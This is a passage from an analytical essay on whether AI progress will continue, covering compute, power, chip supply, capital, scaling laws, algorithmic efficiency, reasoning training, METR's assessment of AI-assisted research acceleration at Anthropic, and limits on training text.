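ln 400/ln 5 = 3.7 years

Counting from July 2025, that leads to spring 2029. With fourfold annual growth, the date would be late 2029, and with 2.5-fold growth, early 2032.

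The hardware to stay on the faster trend seems to exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, names Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about five days. If training compute grew fivefold each year, the largest run of November 2026 would use about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the site about six weeks. In nine months it could do about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a seventh of the forecast run. But no public estimate shows whether any company has done a run on this scale.

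### Electric power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. The researchers expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030 and simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again. They also expected runs to last three times as long, which spreads out the demand:

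27 MW × 5,000/(4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW

They rounded this to 6 GW, at a time when all US data centres together used about 20 GW on average. Delays are a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity, which they expected to add about 40% to the cost of the chips. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines typically take about ten, and new plants in the US had recently waited five years on average for a grid connection.

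The largest AI data centres are approaching 1 GW, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 6 GW site would exist by early 2029. A company could also divide a training run among several sites, and outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each across all their data centres by the end of 2026.

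But much of that power is not available for training. The 2024 forecast assumed that a company could devote up to 80% of its capacity to one run. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that AI power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If training gets a third, a company needs 18 GW in total to supply a 6 GW run. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, so a run of this size by 2030 looks possible but would require several more years of rapid construction.

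### Chip production

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. Epoch AI assumed a single company could get about a fifth of the supply, so the world would need around 100 million. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million. The computing power of the chips they sell each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will pass 100 million in late 2027, well ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

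Two stages of production could interrupt this growth: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors busy. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites evidence that the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only 12% of advanced processor production. They could therefore get little more packaging or high-bandwidth memory by outbidding other buyers. Further growth needs new factories, which take years to build, although memory makers can also convert lines that make ordinary memory.

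Epoch AI expected power to become a limit before chips did. The packaging and memory figures suggest that chip supply was at least as tight as power in 2025, and the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Growth in chip sales may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

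### Capital

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. This is consistent with compute growing fivefold a year while performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49, since 5/1.49 is about 3.4. If costs keep growing at Epoch AI's rate, a frontier run in spring 2029 would cost about $50 billion.

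A company has to pay for the machines before using them, so the initial outlay is larger. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. A company could use such a machine to train several models and serve customers.

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. These companies can't keep increasing their spending for long without outside money or much higher revenue. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that companies may cut back sharply if the investments fail to pay off. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers continued growth feasible, but lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply shortages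 among the most credible reasons it might not happen.

### Delay within very large runs

Chips can process many tokens at once, but each update to the weights has to wait for the one before it. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens add little to what the model learns. Above that size, a bigger run needs more updates in sequence, and each update takes some time no matter how many chips are used.

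Epoch AI worked out an extreme case in which data centres across the US train one model over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run then has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies a run of

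6 × D²/20 = 6 × 10³¹ FLOP

This limit is 300 times the forecast run. Delays inside the data centres lower it, but even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is 15 times the forecast. If training compute grows 5 times a year, the largest runs would not reach that level until about the end of 2030. Sending the updates also takes a lot of bandwidth, but companies can add more by laying fibre, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

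### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

The most serious argument for a slowdown is that the leading companies have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with a share s, after t years they will need

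s × (company growth/world growth)ᵗ

If they started with 20% of the world's compute, they would need 36% after two years and 84% after five. But compute sold is now growing only 2.5× a year, and at that rate they would need 51% after two years and 82% after three. They would have to take most of this from competitors such as Google and Meta, which own many of the chips, and from everyone else who uses AI.

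Once the companies can no longer increase their share of total compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. The big cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and the compute each dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year, so the total compute sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. For it to grow fourfold a year again, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

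The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate that under OpenAI's compute projection, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without more hardware.

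In response to the more pessimistic reading, Epoch AI argues that slower growth would not mean a sudden stop. New chips add to the old ones, so the stock keeps growing even if spending does not. Suppose compute has been growing 2.5× a year and spending then levels off. If the old chips stay in use, the stock would still grow about 1.9× in the next year and 1.7× in the year after. Better algorithms would also get more out of each chip. A company could also move some of its chips from serving users to training, though it can do this only once and would lose revenue.

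Supply may also expand faster than the recent trend. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and revenue on that scale can pay for new factories. Epoch AI considers that rate of revenue growth almost certainly unsustainable, and the factories would take years to open.

The date of a slowdown is much harder to predict than the slowdown itself, because Epoch AI's estimates of each company's compute are tentative. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and the total grows 2.5× a year, they would need 80% of it by the end of 2028. If they started with 15% and the total keeps tripling each year, they would not need 80% until late 2031.

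## What drives the gains: scale, better algorithms and reasoning training

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth would depend on how much of the recent progress came from compute. Developers have also found algorithms that get more out of each operation, and since 2024 they have added large amounts of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The contribution of each source is hard to estimate, partly because some algorithms help only in very large training runs.

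### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and compute. For a language model, the error is usually the loss on text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct token. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69.

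In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible error. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as it trains on more text.

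The team made mistakes in the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

DeepMind's program stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original researchers later confirmed. The resulting formula implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected formula implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model.

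With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

The reducible error is therefore 0.157. If a developer divides extra compute between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible error falls in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^(−0.178)

Ten times as much compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, and so removes about a third.

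| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000× | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible error, but less in absolute terms. Halving the reducible error takes about 49 times the compute. Using all the extra compute for a larger model works less well. A tenfold increase in parameters alone removes 29% of the reducible error, and no increase in parameters can bring that error below 0.075, the part that comes from limited data.

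The table extrapolates far beyond the data behind the formula, since the largest models used to fit it had just over 16 billion parameters. With DeepMind's original numbers, the gain from tenfold compute would be 30% instead of 34%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on dividing compute holds up when the analysis changes, but other formulas may predict performance better. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), an alternative formula had an error of 0.47 when predicting larger models, against 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula, although the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions. "About a third" is a reasonable summary of the gain from tenfold compute, but the figure could change with a different fit or formula.

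### Smooth error and sudden jumps in scores

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small language models and appeared in larger ones, often abruptly. On some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule often creates the apparent jump in ability as models grow. If an answer counts only when all n of its tokens are right, and each token is right independently with probability p, the answer is correct with probability pⁿ.

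| Chance for each token | All 10 tokens right | All 30 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

The model improves steadily, but someone who saw only the last column might think it had suddenly learned the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable all-or-nothing score.

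Wei replied that the exact answer is often what matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model that goes from 4% to 74% on 30-token answers has become useful, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. So the scoring rule explains many of the jumps but probably not all.

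A smooth measure can reveal progress before the headline score moves, but forecasters have to choose that measure in advance and know which level of it makes the task possible.

### How researchers measure better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The most direct way to measure it is to train an old and a new design to the same score and compare the compute each used. Hernandez and Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

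Repeating old training runs at today's scale would be too expensive, so most estimates for language models are statistical. Suppose a model from 2020 reached some score with 10²³ FLOP and a model from 2023 reached it with 4 × 10²¹. The compute needed fell 25-fold in three years, or by a factor of 2.9 a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in effect made many such comparisons at once by adding a time trend to a scaling law and fitting it to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023.

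Other estimates are less formal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a figure in a January 2025 essay without publishing the data behind it. Aaron Scher's forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models that reached the same level on capability indices on different dates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
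| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks that match AlexNet | 1.7× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models' prediction of text | 2.8× (range 1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Amodei | Frontier language models | about 4× |
| Scher | Later models catching up with earlier ones | possibly 60× |

The highest figure covers more kinds of progress than the others. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which takes little compute only because someone has already trained the large one. Better data and reinforcement learning also raise index scores without reducing the compute that pretraining needs to reach a given loss. A figure of 60 could therefore be accurate for catching up with an old model but far too high for building the next frontier model.

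The choice of estimate changes the whole account of progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for 41% of the growth:

ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 5) = 0.41

If training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved 60-fold, algorithms would account for 72% of the gains. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%. With the same growth in compute, a 60% share would require algorithms to improve 11-fold a year and an 80% share more than 600-fold, so the 80% figure makes sense only if training compute has been growing much more slowly.

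### Algorithms that need scale

All these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, and could account for a gain of less than 10 times. Innovations they had not tested added less than another 10 times, according to other studies. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100 times, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

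The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found much of the gain that was still unexplained. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced, grew with the size of the training run. Most other innovations showed little such effect. When the researchers extrapolated the transformer's advantage to the largest runs of 2023, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

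Suppose, as a made-up example, that the reducible error falls as C^(−0.12) with an old design and C^(−0.15) with a new one, and that the designs are equally good at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The old design would need ten times as much compute to match the new one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 100 times as much to match it at 10²⁴. An analyst who compared these two results would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though neither design had changed.

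Some of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress since 2017 may therefore be the same invention producing larger gains as training runs grow. If so, subtracting compute's contribution from the total is a poor way to estimate how much progress would have happened without more compute. Slower growth in compute would also slow the measured gains in efficiency. Developers with small budgets should have seen algorithmic progress well below the headline estimates.

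Gundlach and colleagues worked with small models, so the large gain is an extrapolation. A factor of about three also remains unexplained. The period they studied ends before reasoning training began, and reasoning training may follow a different pattern.

### Reasoning training and longer answers

In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a pretrained model makes several attempts at each problem. One common method compares each attempt's reward r with the average for that problem:

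advantage = (r − mean)/standard deviation

If four of 16 attempts succeed and a success earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

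The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reasoning training had raised one of its models' scores from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model's answers also became much longer during training, as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

Longer answers use more compute every time someone asks a question. OpenAI's launch report for o1 in September 2024 showed accuracy rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on answering. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which did not have this training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and having a scoring program choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. The increase from 74% to 93% took up to a thousand times as much compute per problem, so it would be worthwhile only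 when a right answer is very valuable.

Reasoning training is the best available explanation for the faster rise of capability indices after 2024. Reasoning models drove the acceleration in three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. It is less clear whether reasoning training can keep producing gains at that rate.

Reinforcement learning may improve reasoning only by bringing out abilities the pretrained model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts. NVIDIA researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions the original model never found, however often it tried.

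Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the gain can be very valuable. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so it looks almost as good in their kind of test as a model that always succeeds. But it would be nearly useless without a way to recognise the right attempt.

Another doubt concerns how much compute reinforcement learning needs. Companies could expand it quickly at first because it used so little of their compute. If it started at 1% of a training budget and grew fiftyfold a year while the budget grew fivefold, it would take up the entire budget after two years and could then grow no faster than the budget. Ge and colleagues also expected the gains from reasoning to level off. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the returns are poor as well. From OpenAI's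 charts, he estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of giving a model 100 times as much compute to answer with.

Gains continued for two years after o1, which rules out the simplest version of the one-time view, that o1 brought a single jump and the old trend then resumed. But reasoning training could still have a limit that takes several years to reach. The newest models combine it with better pretraining, better data and more compute for answering, so we can't tell from their scores how much more any one of these methods can add.

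### METR's investigation at Anthropic

AI systems may now be speeding up the search for better algorithms. METR examined this possibility at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to unpublished test scores, training data and about 15 employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The main public evidence on how fast Anthropic's models are improving is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls the AECI. Since October 2025, the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but its researchers would not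 be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends heavily on which models and benchmarks go into it. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it also covers unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

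In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without its trend lines and argued that the points also fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This is an informal reading of a few points, but Epoch AI also had difficulty telling a jump from a change of speed when reasoning models arrived. The recent trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Epoch AI's public index has been rising by 14 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's earlier progress was about normal. An unusually slow start, which METR lists among the reasons it might have overstated the change, would then not explain the acceleration.

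METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute for training, but it had been doing so before as well. METR's tentative estimate is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

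Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes how much of the progress came from compute, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

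METR's judgement is more credible than a company's own claim because METR is independent. AP reports that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models. But METR says that its researchers disagreed and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report is good evidence that progress on Anthropic's benchmarks sped up, but much weaker evidence for the 80% figure.

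The benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program or language model can score, so the result may not extend to less clearly defined work. Naam sees much slower growth in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks than in benchmark results, which is a reason for caution, although the data come from another company.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI assistance did double the pace, it must have sped up research by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

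Measured on a logarithmic scale, capability grows at a rate c + a, where c comes from training compute and a from better algorithms. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, the new rate of algorithmic progress a′ must satisfy

c + a′ = 2(c + a)

a′/a = 2 + c/a

Algorithms now have to improve three times as fast as before if they and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute.

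Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up from labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks it may take about ten times as much today, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. But METR regards those polls as very weak evidence, and people have misjudged their own speed before, so the similarity between the two figures doesn't confirm either.

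### Greater spending as a rival explanation

METR's conclusion about compute covers training runs, but a company also uses compute for experiments. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to greater spending as an explanation for the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, develops a similar argument with a formula in which software progress is proportional to

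labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Suppose AI triples the amount of useful labour. With the same compute, progress would be about 1.83 times as fast (3^0.55). But faster researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to buy more compute for them. If compute also triples, progress becomes three times as fast. Speed has then risen by 2 times its original level, and labour alone would have raised it by 0.83, or about 41% of that. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the gain once the extra compute is counted.

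The division is partly a matter of definition. On a logarithmic scale, labour's share in this example is 55%, and someone could also credit AI with the extra compute, because the company would not have bought it otherwise. If AI assistance is enough by itself, progress could keep accelerating on Anthropic's existing hardware, but if experiments need to grow in step with labour, limits on chips, power and money would slow research as well as training.

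METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, not even a shortage of experimental compute. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such extrapolations. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each round may give a smaller boost than the last.

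Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to add a further 4% improvement. That 4% adds another 1.6%, and the rounds together come to

10%/(1 − 0.4) = 16.7%

The feedback is useful, but each round adds less than the one before. The process would sustain itself if each round added at least as much. Wu's rough calculation in September 2026, made before METR's report came out, put the feedback below that level but getting stronger. Wu also warns that AI may improve more at the benchmarks used in AI research than at other valuable work. An index made mostly of tasks that a program can mark could not be used to detect this gap.

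## Whether training data will run out

Better algorithms and more computing power are of limited use without data to train on. The first concern on Marcus's list was that deep learning needs too much data. This worry is practical as well as theoretical, because developers keep training on more text and the supply of human-written text is limited.

### Children and language models

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to research cited by Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Qwen3, a model that Alibaba released in April 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens. An English token is about 0.8 words on average, so the ratio is roughly

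(36 × 10¹² × 0.8)/10⁸ = 288,000

Someone who heard 7 million words a year would need about 4 million years to hear that many.

This comparison counts only words. Children also see and handle the things people talk about. Sight may speed up learning, but it can't be the whole explanation, because blind children learn language largely without difficulty (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). Children also speak and get answers, while a model in pretraining only reads. Evolution may also have given the brain a head start that a network with random weights lacks. And a frontier model has far more to learn than a child does, because it learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming.

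Since 2023 the BabyLM contest has tested what networks can learn from at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. One of its tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

The first winner scored 85% on BLiMP, compared with 84% for Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. But the winner went through its text more than 450 times, so it processed about 45 billion words in all. The organisers had also removed test questions containing words that rarely appeared in the contest's training text, which probably helped the small models.

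In the second contest, the best model came within 2.5 points of people on grammar. But on a test of world knowledge, most entries scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 58.4%. The contest's text consisted largely of conversation, subtitles and children's stories, so it may not have contained the necessary facts. Adding images didn't help either, as none of the entries trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models.

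Entries that used more compute generally scored better that year. From 2025 the organisers limited most entries to about ten passes through the text, partly because they thought hundreds of repetitions were unrealistic for a child. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, 2025) reports that compute did not fully explain the scores, so some methods probably made better use of the data. A new track let models learn by interacting with a teacher model, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that its entries did not beat the best text-only ones.

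Networks can therefore learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, though usually with far more repetition than a child gets. The trillions of extra words probably matter more for facts and skills, and no training method can extract a fact that the text doesn't contain.

### Estimating the stock of text

The best-known forecast of when text will run out comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*. They started with the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

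250 billion × 7,000/4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their median estimate is higher, 510 trillion, because they also modelled the uncertainty in each number. The 95% range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is repetitive or poor. From experiments with filtering, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse. They then adjusted the total upwards because a model can read the same text several times. With 20% of the text usable and repetition tripling its value, the result is

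510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens

The published estimate of the text available for training is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once, so the amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

In 2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in

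ln 30/ln 2.4 = 3.9 years

The researchers combined this trend with a forecast based on compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C FLOP uses √(20C/6) tokens, so one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 410 trillion. In the combined forecast, developers use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median year of 2028.

The date also depends on how much text developers use relative to the size of their models. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so companies often use more than 20 tokens per parameter. In *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the paper, Epoch AI calculates that using five times that ratio would bring the date forward to 2027.

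According to an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, high-quality text would run out by 2024. It was wrong mainly because it underestimated carefully filtered web pages and assumed that training models on the same text more than once would not help. The *International AI Safety Report* still puts the amount of high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, which matches the old estimate. Llama 3 had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens by April 2024, so 10 trillion is too low to be a limit in practice.

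### Where training sets stand in 2026

Qwen3's training set was 2.4 times as large as the one Llama 3 had used a year earlier, which matches the growth rate in the forecast. If the largest sets kept growing at that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about September 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that training sets for language models in general are growing faster, at 3.7-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to about the end of 2026.

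It is hard to tell which path developers are on. Epoch AI's list of training sets ends in August 2025. Its largest entry is 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day has only 23 trillion, so the larger figure is doubtful. OpenAI and Google did not disclose how much data they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Compute gives only a rough check. The forecast's 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 100 times Grok 4's training compute, and at fivefold annual growth the largest run would reach it in mid-2028.

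The supply of text is growing much more slowly than demand. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, has over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). At that rate, the archive grows by at most 20% a year. The training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would use about 820 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, nearly three times the estimated stock.

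Running out of training text would slow progress from pretraining gradually. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, training on 300 trillion tokens would leave a data-related error of 0.010, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. Developers could also keep making models larger without adding text. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before they level off.

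### Reading the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how repeating training data affects a model's loss. For one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens, repeated four times, and another of the same size on 178 billion different tokens, used once. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

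With U unique tokens and R repetitions after the first pass, they estimated that the training is worth about as much as a single pass through

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

The estimates in the later rows are optimistic, because some models trained on the same text 44 times got worse partway through training, which the formula doesn't predict. Adding the gains from repetition to the forecast would also count some of them twice, since the 300 trillion tokens already include several passes. Going from four passes to 16 would nearly triple the value of the text but use four times as much compute for a model of the same size.

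Better training methods may get more from each pass over the data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size matters considerably, but that the best setting can require too many sequential updates to be practical. Its largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced up to half of the ordinary text with computer code, and scores on language tasks did not fall. They suggest doubling a dataset by adding code and then training on it four times, which gives eight times as many training tokens. This is most useful for languages with little written text. Developers of the largest English models already use a lot of code, so they have less to gain.

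### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Even if all of this were as useful as filtered text, it would increase the stock only 6.5-fold, enough for about two more years of growth at 2.4-fold a year. Images and video could still teach models things that text describes poorly, such as how objects move. The BabyLM results give little reason to expect images to improve language ability much, although the models tested were tiny.

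Social media and private messages contain perhaps 2,000 trillion more tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, and the companies that hold them are competitors. Paying people to write new text is not a better option. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Text written by models

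Models can produce text much more cheaply than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, but it is unclear whether another model can learn anything useful from that text.

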